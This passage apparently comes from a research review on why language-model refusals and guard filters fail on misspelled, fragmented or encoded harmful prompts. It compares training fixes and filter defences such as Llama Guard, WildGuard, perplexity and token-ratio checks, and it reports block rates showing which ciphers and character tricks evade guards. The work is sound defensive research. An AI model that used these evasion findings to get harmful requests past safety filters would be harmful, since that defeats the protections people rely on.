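A patch at the altered word would be more informative. A researcher could copy the intact word's hidden state to the position of the last fragment, one layer at a time, and find the latest layer at which this still restores refusal. After that layer, the information from the word that affects refusal has already passed to other positions. This test would miss harm that the model represents elsewhere in the prompt, and *Before the Last Token* reports that evidence of harm in jailbreak prompts can be spread over many earlier tokens.

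### Training on the missing examples

If missing data caused the problem, adding it should help. Li and colleagues trained 55 versions of their models using two common training methods and evaluated them in a grid of 68 conditions.

In supervised training, the model learns to produce a given reply, here a refusal to a fragmented harmful prompt. In preference training, it learns to favour one reply over another. The researchers used a form of preference training called direct preference optimization (DPO), which reduces the quantity

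L = −log σ( β [ log p(y₊)/p₀(y₊) − log p(y₋)/p₀(y₋) ] )

Here y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ is the other one. p is the probability the model assigns to a reply, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds.

No DPO setting gave a repair that kept working across different random starting points and sets of training prompts, though some may have worked in a single run. This conclusion covers the three model families in which the researchers could rule out the number of training prompts as an explanation.

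One possible reason is that L depends only on the difference between the two replies, so training can reduce it by making one particular harmful answer less likely without making a refusal more likely. The model may then give a different harmful answer.

Supervised training stopped the fragmented prompts from working in three of the five model families, but those models also refused more harmless prompts. The researchers call this a global collapse because the models had become more likely to refuse in general, instead of learning to recognise harm in fragmented text. They propose a paired test called Conv-Benign to tell a selective repair from a collapse.

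Such a collapse is unsurprising if the new examples mostly pair fragments with refusals. Refusing anything that looks unusual would fit those examples about as well as recognising harm, and is probably easier to learn. Xue and colleagues saw a similar effect in ordinary text, where refusal spread to harmless prompts whose hidden states resembled those of harmful training prompts.

Harmless altered prompts are therefore essential in both training and testing. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested Tülu-3-8B with look-alike characters at different stages of its training, and their results show what a test of only harmful prompts would miss.

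| Stage of training | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99% | 79% |
| Preference (DPO) | 90% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning | 94% | 48% |

Judging by the first column alone, the later stages would seem to have made the model slightly less safe. Tülu's developers had included harmless examples to reduce unnecessary refusals, but those examples were in plain text.

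### Is missing data the cause?

Li and colleagues conclude that the missing data is "necessary but not sufficient" for a repair under the training method they used. Their experiments support "not sufficient" better than "necessary". Adding fragmented prompts did not produce a selective repair, so the data alone was not enough. To show that it is necessary, they would also have to show that no repair works without it. Tülu became better at distinguishing harmful from harmless look-alike text after a general training programme, which suggests that some progress is possible by other means.

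The training method was also limited. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to them:

W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices. B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W, and training changes only B and A. The researchers used a rank of 16, so B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the about 16.8 million in W. Training every weight, or including fragmented prompts from the start of safety training, might have worked better.

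Even with full training, a developer can't include every kind of altered text in the data. *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (2026) tested models on language games, which alter text by fixed rules, and found that safety training on one form did not carry over to very slight variations of it. If the same is true of misspelling, a model trained on one style of fragmented prompt could still fail on another.

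What the model learns to do with the data also seems to matter. Aswal and Jaiswal retrained Llama's later layers, using the model's own behaviour on plain text as the target. This did reduce compliance, but they did not check whether the model refused harmless misspelled prompts more often.

Missing data is therefore plausibly part of the explanation but, like the generalisation-gap hypothesis, it doesn't show which of the fragment, mismatch and enforcement accounts is right.

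### Which remedies have been tested on refusal

Other researchers have tried to make models less sensitive to how text is split or presented. Most of them measured whether the model could still answer questions, so their results show a gain in ability but not the effect on refusal.

| Change to the model | Measured refusal? | Kind of altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised or preference training on fragmented prompts | Yes | Fragmented words |
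| Consistency training | Yes | Role-play and added text |
| Random splits during training | No | Re-split words |
| Removing leftover tokens from the vocabulary | No | Misspelled words |
| Reading bytes instead of tokens | No | Altered programming prompts |

Better reading without better refusal could even make safety worse, by widening the range of harmful requests that a model understands and answers.

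### Random splits during training

Ordinary models already tolerate unusual splits fairly well, but not completely. According to *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), re-splitting a prompt can change the model's internal computation enough that it solves a programming problem with a different kind of algorithm.

Varying how words are split during training is a direct way to increase this tolerance. *StochasTok* (2025) introduced a method that picks a token at random, replaces it with two smaller tokens that spell the same text, and repeats this as often as the developer chooses. The method works with any tokenizer, and developers can use it during general training or on an existing model.

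Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, found that this method can't reach every valid split. For example, "revolution" can be split into "re", "vol" and "ution", which are all tokens in their example vocabulary. But neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token, so no sequence of two-way splits produces those three pieces. The researchers developed alternatives that can reach all splits and choose with equal probability among those with the same number of pieces.

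They then trained a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. The table shows its accuracy on normal text and the change, in percentage points, when they split the questions at random.

| Splits used in training | Accuracy, normal split | Change with random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok, few extra splits | 94.8% | −11.7 |
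| StochasTok, more extra splits | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Even choice among splits, few extra splits | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Even choice among splits, more extra splits | 96.2% | −0.6 |

Training on random splits did not reduce accuracy on normal text. It helped less when the researchers chose the splits most likely to cause mistakes. Accuracy then fell to 6.1% for the model trained on canonical splits and to 69.6% for the best of the models trained on splits chosen with equal probability. How well a model handles random changes is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles changes chosen to make it fail.

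Steger and colleagues also compared stages of training in a much smaller model, with 50 million parameters. Random splits in general training gave only mild protection if later training used canonical splits. Adding random splits to the later training helped a lot. The experiment did not involve refusal, but safety training is also a late stage, so it might have to include random splits to protect refusal.

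The researchers also reduced the effect of random splits on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without changing its weights, by randomly splitting the ten solved examples they showed it before each question. With normal examples, random splits lowered its accuracy on the letter questions from 83.9% to 70.3%. With randomly split examples, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 81.7%. The gains on general knowledge and common-sense questions were smaller.

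To look for internal changes, the researchers compared hidden states for 50 different splits of each of 10,000 common tokens. The states for a given token were closer together in models trained on random splits. If the mismatch account is right, such a change should strengthen refusal, because later layers would receive more similar input from the split word and the intact one. The successful training also used LoRA, so this kind of small correction can teach a model to tolerate splits, at least for a narrow task.

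### Consistency training

Developers can train a model to treat two versions of a prompt alike, instead of giving it new refusals to copy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, paired plain harmful requests with versions wrapped in role-play or other added text. They kept only the pairs where the model refused the plain version and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

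They compared two methods. The first trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the reply it gave to the plain one. The second trains it to have the same hidden states, by reducing

average over l and t of ‖h(l, t, wrapped) − h₀(l, t, plain)‖²

where h is the hidden state at layer l and position t, and h₀ is the one from the model before training. The two prompts have different lengths, so this method compares only the stretch of identical tokens at the end of both.

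The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The harmless prompts were ones that looked harmful, so they are a demanding test.

| What the training matched | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Replies | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one of the two jailbreak collections, matching replies cut the success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse noticeably more harmless prompts. Adding harmless examples to the training is standard practice, and Irpan and colleagues expect it would correct this, but they did not include any.

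Preference training also worked in these tests, often as well as matching replies, though it led to more refusals of harmless prompts. DPO's failure on fragmented words therefore can't be due to a general weakness of the method. The difference must come from the models, the amount of data or the kind of alteration.

Training a model to match replies worked better than training it to match hidden states, as Aswal and Jaiswal also found. In a related experiment, training a small Gemma model to give matching replies to two prompts moved its hidden states for those prompts further apart. That experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but it shows that a model can learn to behave the same way on two prompts without representing them alike. Low similarity between a split word and the intact one doesn't by itself prevent a refusal.

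Irpan and his colleagues did not test misspelled or re-split words. Matching replies would be easy to apply to such words, since it needs only a plain and an altered version of each prompt. Matching hidden states would be harder, because the identical ending shared by the two versions starts only after the last altered word, so the training would never directly compare the altered words with the originals.

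### Removing leftover tokens

Some fragments cause trouble because the model has rarely seen them. Many are intermediate tokens from byte-pair merging, such as "includ", which was built as a step toward "include" and "including" but hardly ever appears as a token in normal text. A misspelling can make the tokenizer produce one of these tokens.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, developed a way to find and remove these leftovers. For each token, they calculate

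R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

F₁ is how often the token appears on its own in a large body of text, and F₂ is how often it appears inside longer tokens built from it. A low R suggests a leftover, but useful units such as the prefix "re" also have a low R. The researchers also check how varied the neighbouring tokens are. Many different tokens can follow "re", while only a few, such as "e" and "ing", usually follow "includ".

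By this measure, between 4% and 10% of the mainly English tokens in six widely used vocabularies are leftovers. When one appears, LiteToken splits it into smaller pieces and merges them again without using the removed tokens, and the model needs no further training. For example, the Qwen tokenizer divides "corruptions" into "cor" and "ruptions", and LiteToken changes this to "corruption" and "s".

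To test how LiteToken affects the handling of misspellings, Sun and colleagues made small changes to 10,000 questions, each chosen to produce a leftover token. For example, adding a letter to "assembly" can leave the rare fragment "sembly". The errors lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.78 points with the original tokenizer and 0.82 with LiteToken. Qwen3-32B lost 0.98 and 0.29 points, respectively.

These gains overstate how much LiteToken helps with misspellings. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on misspelled questions rose by 0.50, from 79.66 with the original tokenizer to 80.16 with LiteToken. The rest of the reduction in the gap between correctly spelled and misspelled questions came from a slightly lower score on the correctly spelled ones. The larger model's score on misspelled questions rose by only 0.18. The test used exactly the errors LiteToken is designed to handle, so the benefit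 for ordinary misspellings is probably even smaller.

Sun and colleagues suggest that rare tokens make models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, but they did not measure refusal. Removing rare tokens would address at most one kind of fragment. A misspelled word can also break into common tokens, such as "advance" and "d" in Busigin and Pinter's experiments, and the model may still fail to rebuild it.

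### Byte-level models

A more radical option is to use a byte-level model, which takes raw bytes as input instead of tokens. Each string then has only one possible input sequence, so nobody can re-split it. Misspelling "table" as "tabel" only swaps two bytes, but it may cause a tokenizer to produce completely different pieces.

*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) compared 7-billion-parameter models on programming tasks, using both original and altered prompts. One model learned mostly from tokenized text but could also work directly on bytes.

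| Model | Solved, original prompts | Solved, altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 32.9% | 14.9% |
| Bytes | 26.2% | 18.7% |
| Mostly tokens in training, bytes in use | 32.9% | 19.1% |

The byte-level model kept 71% of its score on altered prompts and the token-based model kept 45%, but the byte-level model started from a lower score. The mixed approach avoided that lower starting score and did slightly better on altered prompts. Much of the advantage came from changes to spaces and indentation, which matter in code but have little to do with misspelled words.

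The study did not test refusal, and byte-level models could still fail to refuse misspelled requests. They have to build every word from small pieces throughout training, but their safety training would still consist mostly of correctly spelled prompts. If refusal depends on familiar sequences, it could become tied to byte sequences just as it could to token sequences.

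## How separate filters handle altered text

When a company runs a separate filter, both the filter and the model it protects process each request. They often differ in tokenizer, size and training, so one can recover a meaning that the other misses. If the model recovers the meaning of an altered request and the filter doesn't, only the model's own safety training can stop the request.

### Why two readers can disagree

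Tokenizers can split the same word differently, even when it is spelled correctly. One classifier uses byte-pair encoding and splits "Revoked" into "Rev" and "oked". Another uses the Unigram method, which picks the most probable combination of pieces, and splits it into "R" and "evoked". A third has the whole word in its vocabulary. *TokenBreak* (2025), by Schulz, Yeung and Evans of the security company HiddenLayer, gives this example and reports that small spelling changes defeated some text classifiers, depending on their tokenizer.

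A filter has to check every request, which is a reason to keep it small, but smaller models usually handle fragments less well than larger models in the same family. A small filter could therefore fail on text that a larger model can interpret.

A filter's training may also cover fewer kinds of text than the language model's. OpenAI's moderation service flagged far fewer misspelled Hindi-English prompts than plain English ones, although GPT-4o-mini could usually follow the misspelled prompts.

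Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case. The proof depends on prompts designed to exploit the difference in computing power, so it doesn't show how often filters fail on ordinary misspellings or common encodings.

### Testing whether a guard represents the harm

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues studied why guards miss altered text. They gave Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, in plain text and in 19 altered forms. Twelve were byte and character ciphers, such as Base64 and Morse code. Two changed the order of letters or words, and five changed the surface of the text, for example with look-alike or invisible characters. A sentence before each altered prompt named the encoding.

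For each prompt, the researchers recorded the guard's verdict and its hidden states. They trained a probe on plain prompts to separate harmful from harmless ones, then applied it to the altered prompts without retraining. The probe could use any of 32 layers at two positions, the end of the request and the end of the whole input. If the probe still worked on the altered prompts, the guard had probably represented the harmful content. A guard that represented the harmful content but still returned "safe" had a policy failure.

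Testing a probe at 64 combinations of layer and position will often turn up one that works by luck. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels 200 times and recorded the best score from each shuffle, to measure how well a probe could score by luck alone. The probe passed this test on 17 of the 19 altered forms for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard, but most of those results were wrong.

One reason was that the harmful prompts were longer on average, so the probe could use length as an easy clue. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length removed this advantage.

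The researchers also needed to know which forms a guard could decode at all. A guard returns only a verdict, so they couldn't ask it to write out the original text. Instead, they asked the general model each guard was built on, Llama-3.1-8B for Llama Guard and Mistral-7B for WildGuard. An answer counted as a success if it contained the original text or closely resembled it. Llama-3.1-8B never decoded 12 of the 19 forms, and Mistral-7B never decoded 14.

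Any probe score on those forms must come from something other than decoded content, assuming a guard can't decode what its base model can't. The researchers used these scores to set a minimum for the others:

minimum = average AUROC on undecodable forms + 2 × standard deviation

Finally, they tested the probe only on altered versions of prompts it had not seen in plain text, and the highest score fell from 0.985 to 0.845. A probe that has seen a prompt in plain text can recognise an altered version of it, as happened in the withdrawn experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

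| Check, each added to those above | Llama Guard 3: forms that pass | WildGuard: forms that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label shuffling | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffling among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Score above the minimum | 4 | 4 |
| Prompts the probe had not seen | 3 | 4 |

The checks undermined the apparent main finding, that Llama Guard represented the harm in 77 of 100 prompts written in a letter-shift cipher but blocked none of them. Its base model could not decode the cipher at all, so the probe was almost certainly detecting something else.

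### What the two guards blocked

The guards' verdicts can be read without a probe, so they are available for every form. The table shows how many prompts out of 100 each guard blocked. For altered text, the harmless figure is calculated as the harmful rate minus the reported gap between the two rates.

| Form of the text | Llama Guard 3: harmful | Llama Guard 3: harmless | WildGuard: harmful | WildGuard: harmless |
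|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98 | 23 | 99 | 45 |
| Look-alike characters | 92 | 39 | 75 | 23 |
| Invisible zero-width characters | 83 | 29 | 71 | 23 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Added accent marks | 79 | 42 | 25 | 5 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 29 | 73 | 29 |
| Twelve ciphers | 0–2 | not reported | 0 | not reported |

Full-width letters, which are wide versions of Latin letters for use alongside Chinese and Japanese, illustrate the two-reader problem. Llama Guard blocked 85 of the harmful prompts written this way and WildGuard blocked none, although the two guards are about the same size. A company that tested only one of them would be misled about how filters handle full-width letters.

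Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts under the ciphers. They blocked none when the letters were in reverse order, and none in one of the five surface forms.

### Which failure explains which alteration

Invisible characters give the best evidence of a policy failure. The probe scored about 0.77 for both guards, above their minimums of 0.71 and 0.66, so both represented at least some of the harmful content. By the researchers' count, Llama Guard represented the harm in about 8 of 100 prompts it failed to block, and WildGuard in about 7.

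Those counts are less reliable than the probe scores. The researchers counted a prompt as represented if it scored higher than 75% of the harmless prompts in the same form, so a quarter of harmless prompts also meet this threshold. WildGuard missed 29 harmful prompts. If its hidden states for all 29 had looked like those for harmless prompts, about 7 would still have been counted as represented, which is as many as the researchers found. Llama Guard missed 17, so about 4 would have been counted in the same way, but the researchers found 8. The case for a policy failure is therefore stronger for Llama Guard.

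When prompts contained look-alike characters, the guards still represented much of the harm internally and blocked most of the prompts. Too few prompts with strong probe scores got through to show that policy failures caused the misses.

The simplest explanation for the ciphers is that the guards could not decode them. This is also the most likely explanation for most ciphers, because the base models failed completely on most of the altered forms. Zhang and colleagues record all the ciphers as unmeasured instead of drawing this conclusion, because a linear probe at two positions may miss content that the guard holds in another form.

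A guard might also block text because it looks encoded, without recovering its meaning. The researchers found almost no such cases among the forms that passed their checks, but they used a lenient threshold and gave the probe the prompts beforehand. With new prompts and the stricter threshold, the count rose to between 7 and 26 per 100.

Llama Guard's verdicts on harmless prompts also suggest that it reacts somewhat to how text is written. It blocked 23 harmless prompts in plain text, 39 in look-alike characters and 53 in full-width letters. Either the unusual characters themselves made it more likely to block a prompt, or it could still detect a sensitive topic but missed the details that made the request harmless.

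None of these results shows what caused a guard's verdict. The researchers propose removing the harmful-content direction from the guard's hidden states and checking whether the verdict changes, but they have not run this test.

### Counting characters per token

Some filters check whether text looks unusual before trying to judge its meaning. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a very cheap version that uses only the tokenizer:

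characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

Byte-pair encoding creates long tokens for common strings. Encoded text contains few of these strings, so the tokenizer splits it into short pieces. In the researchers' example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. Moving every letter three places along the alphabet, which turns "table" into "wdeoh", leaves the length unchanged but produces 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags text below 2.92 characters per token for this tokenizer, so it passes the original and flags the shifted version.

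The test covered nearly 20,000 English prompts and five altered versions of each: Base64, binary code, leetspeak, reversed text and the letter shift. With tokenizers from four model families, the method classified between 99.1% and 99.9% of the text correctly.

Zychlinski and Kainan don't report false alarms separately, but their accuracy figures put an upper limit on the rate. With the Gemma 3 tokenizer, the filter was 99.4% accurate on an equal mix of original prompts and Base64 versions. If every mistake were a false alarm, the filter would have wrongly flagged 1.2% of the original prompts. The same calculation gives 0.4% for Llama 3.2. These limits may be too low for other text, because the researchers appear to have chosen the cut-offs on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy.

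The method is much worse at catching ordinary misspelling. The King passage would need 210 tokens to fall below the cut-off, 82 more than it has. If someone misspelled ten words and each error added two tokens, the passage would have 148 tokens, or 4.1 characters per token, and the filter would let it through.

To find a short encoded passage inside ordinary text, the researchers apply the same test to a moving window of five tokens. Smaller windows also make the test more sensitive to harmless words. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Calgary" into three tokens, averaging only 2.3 characters each, so the name could bring a window below the cut-off if the tokens next to it are also short.

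### Perplexity

Other filters flag text with high perplexity. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) )

where p is the probability the model gave to each token xᵢ. If every token had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. The method can be almost free if the model calculates these probabilities anyway, according to Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

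In Zychlinski and Kainan's comparison, which used three small models, perplexity distinguished altered prompts from ordinary ones less clearly than characters per token did. Perplexity is also a poor indicator of whether a prompt is harmful. Aswal and Jaiswal found that harmful and harmless misspelled prompts had similar perplexity. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 fluently written test prompts, although 346 of them led to harmful answers.

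A cut-off that works on one collection of text may fail on another. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, set theirs at 106, using a method meant to keep false alarms to a level such as 1%. The filter caught 28.7% of a large set of jailbreak prompts. The researchers combined this catch rate, c, with the false-alarm rate, f, into one score:

s = √( c × (1 − f) )

The lowest reported score is 45.8%, apparently for the perplexity filter. Solving for f gives 1 − 0.458² / 0.287, or about 27%. That is far above 1%, even though the harmless prompts in this test were ordinary instructions.

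### Normalising the spelling

Another approach is to convert unusual text to a standard form before the filter checks it. Standard Unicode normalisation replaces full-width letters with ordinary ones. WildGuard blocked 99 harmful prompts in plain text and none in full-width letters, so normalising the text first should remove almost all of this weakness.

Look-alike characters are harder to handle because the Cyrillic "а", for example, is a real letter in another alphabet. Standard normalisation doesn't change it, and replacing it everywhere with the Latin "a" would damage Russian text. It is better to replace it only in words whose other letters are all Latin. Invisible characters also have legitimate uses, such as stopping neighbouring letters from joining in Persian.

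Spelling correction is riskier still because it involves guessing. It could change "tabel", an ordinary Dutch word, to "table", or turn a rare name into a common word.

If the filter checks a normalised copy while the model receives the original, much of the risk disappears, because mistakes in the copy can affect the filter's verdict but not the model's answer. Checking both versions and blocking a request if either looks unsafe would catch more unsafe requests, but it would also give harmless requests two chances to be wrongly blocked.

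### Decoding before checking

*DecipherGuard* adds a decoding step before Llama Guard 3. It first tries to decode the text as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the text is in Zulu and, if so, translates it into English. Otherwise, it tries every possible letter shift and looks for a result that a language detector identifies as English. For example, moving every letter back by one would turn "ubcmf" into "table".

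Decoding raised the share of jailbreak prompts that Llama Guard caught from 57.7% to 76.2%, with no change to the guard. The test covered ten kinds of jailbreak in equal numbers, but the decoder could help with only three of them. If those three account for the whole gain, their average catch rate rose from about 13% to about 75%. Llama Guard caught 82% of the same harmful requests in plain text, so decoding reversed most of the drop in detection caused by the jailbreaks.

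This is good evidence that decoding was the missing step for these prompts, though Llama Guard might still have represented their meaning in a form that didn't lead to an "unsafe" verdict. But it caught only 2.6% of the Base64 prompts without help, which is consistent with it being unable to decode them.

The decoding step added about 38 milliseconds to a check that took 333, nearly all of it to try letter shifts. It caused almost no extra false alarms on 2,000 ordinary instructions. The main limitation is that the decoder handles only the three alterations its designers chose, and they tested it on the same three. A different cipher or a misspelled word would pass through unchanged or come out as nonsense.

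Yang and colleagues also retrained Llama Guard on 940 jailbreak prompts. Without the decoder, the retrained guard caught 92.3% of jailbreaks, so it must have caught at least 74% of the three encoded or translated kinds on average. Every training example was labeled "unsafe", so the guard may have learned to block anything in those forms. The researchers tested for false alarms only on ordinary instructions.

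### False alarms on legitimate text

Filters for unusual text mostly burden people who have good reasons to write that way. Programmers, for example, paste code, web addresses and Base64 data. Google's researchers warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and that one cut-off may not suit every topic. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) points out that harmless technical documents, multilingual text and specialist jargon can cause the same problem.

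Characters per token can't reliably distinguish encoded English from ordinary text in languages that tokenizers split heavily, such as Chinese and Arabic. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add GPT-2's tokenizer, which often uses several tokens for one character in these scripts. For example, it turns a three-character Chinese greeting into six tokens. The filter uses this pattern to recognise the script and avoid treating the text as encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic, so encoded text in these languages may get past the filter.

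The extra tokenizer would not help someone writing in an uncommon language that uses plain Latin letters. If that language needs twice as many tokens as English for the same number of characters, ordinary text would average about 2.4 characters per token, below all four cut-offs. The study has no separate results for such languages, or for dialect, code or typing errors.

Perplexity can also become unreliable when words break into many tokens. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study on detecting machine-written text, reports that two detectors based on token probabilities largely failed in languages such as Arabic, Greek and Polish. It attributes the failures to words being split into more tokens, which makes the probabilities less stable.

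Filters that judge meaning can treat languages unequally too. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take. The researchers translated the user's request into five languages and left everything else unchanged, including the action. With the translated requests, some medium-sized guards blocked up to 5 percentage points more harmless actions, and some small ones missed up to 7.4 points more attacks.

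Translation into rarer languages changed more verdicts. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed 1.5% of verdicts and translation into Amharic changed 4.4%, after subtracting the changes caused by adding or removing meaningless spaces. Amharic was the only language with a non-Latin script, so the study can't show whether rarity, script or fragmentation caused the larger effect. Some individual failures were much more severe than these averages. One guard blocked 12% of an agent's steps when a user asked in English for a highly rated hotel in Paris, and 92% when the user asked in Turkish.

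Typing errors had almost no effect on verdicts. The researchers introduced errors into about 8% of eligible words, which excluded names and dates, and verdicts changed by at most about one percentage point more than they did with extra spaces. This is reassuring for people who make occasional mistakes, but a guard could also rely on the agent's actions, which were left unaltered. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts even when the researchers removed the user's request.

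When harmful encoded prompts are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly harmless prompts. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful and encoded. A filter that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 10,000 harmless prompts, or 99% of its total. Blocking every flagged prompt would be hard to justify. These checks are better used to decide which prompts need decoding or a stronger filter.

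Training can also reduce false alarms. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes guards trained in 133 languages on pairs of risky and harmless examples with similar wording, so the guards can't rely on wording to tell the two apart. Applying the same idea to altered text would mean pairing harmful misspelled or encoded prompts with harmless ones altered in the same way.

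### Filters that use the model's own hidden states

A filter that uses the hidden states of the model it protects works from the same tokens and rebuilt words as that model. This avoids the problem of the filter and the model interpreting the same text differently. SingGuard also classifies hidden states, but they are its own, so its interpretation can still differ from the protected model's.

If a model learns to decode a cipher, a probe on its hidden states may detect harmful text written in that cipher without being retrained, as He and colleagues found. A separate guard would have to learn the cipher too.

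The approach also adds little computation, because the model has already done most of what is needed. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) estimates that it takes roughly a millionth of the computation that a separate language-model monitor needs. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes can often detect problems earlier than classifiers that work on text.

On plain text, a small classifier of this kind can come close to a full guard model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes one with 12.6 million parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.16% of the model's size. On the BeaverTails dataset, it had an F1 score of 82.7%, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Two other guards scored 86.7% and 89.9%. These scores don't include misspelled or encoded prompts,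 where sharing the model's hidden states should help most.

A filter that reads the model's own hidden states can still miss harmful prompts and block harmless ones. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts adapted to get past defences. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested a Llama probe with a cut-off chosen to catch about 95% of harmful requests from one collection. The probe also blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests whose topics matched those of harmful ones.

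If the model decodes a cipher only while writing its reply, the probe has to keep running during the reply, as the one by He and colleagues does. Alternatively, a separate classifier can check the prompt and reply together. Anthropic uses this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), and its researchers expect disguised replies to be harder to get past a classifier that can also see the prompt. The classifier still processes the text separately from the model, but it no longer has to decode the text once the model has written it out in decoded form.
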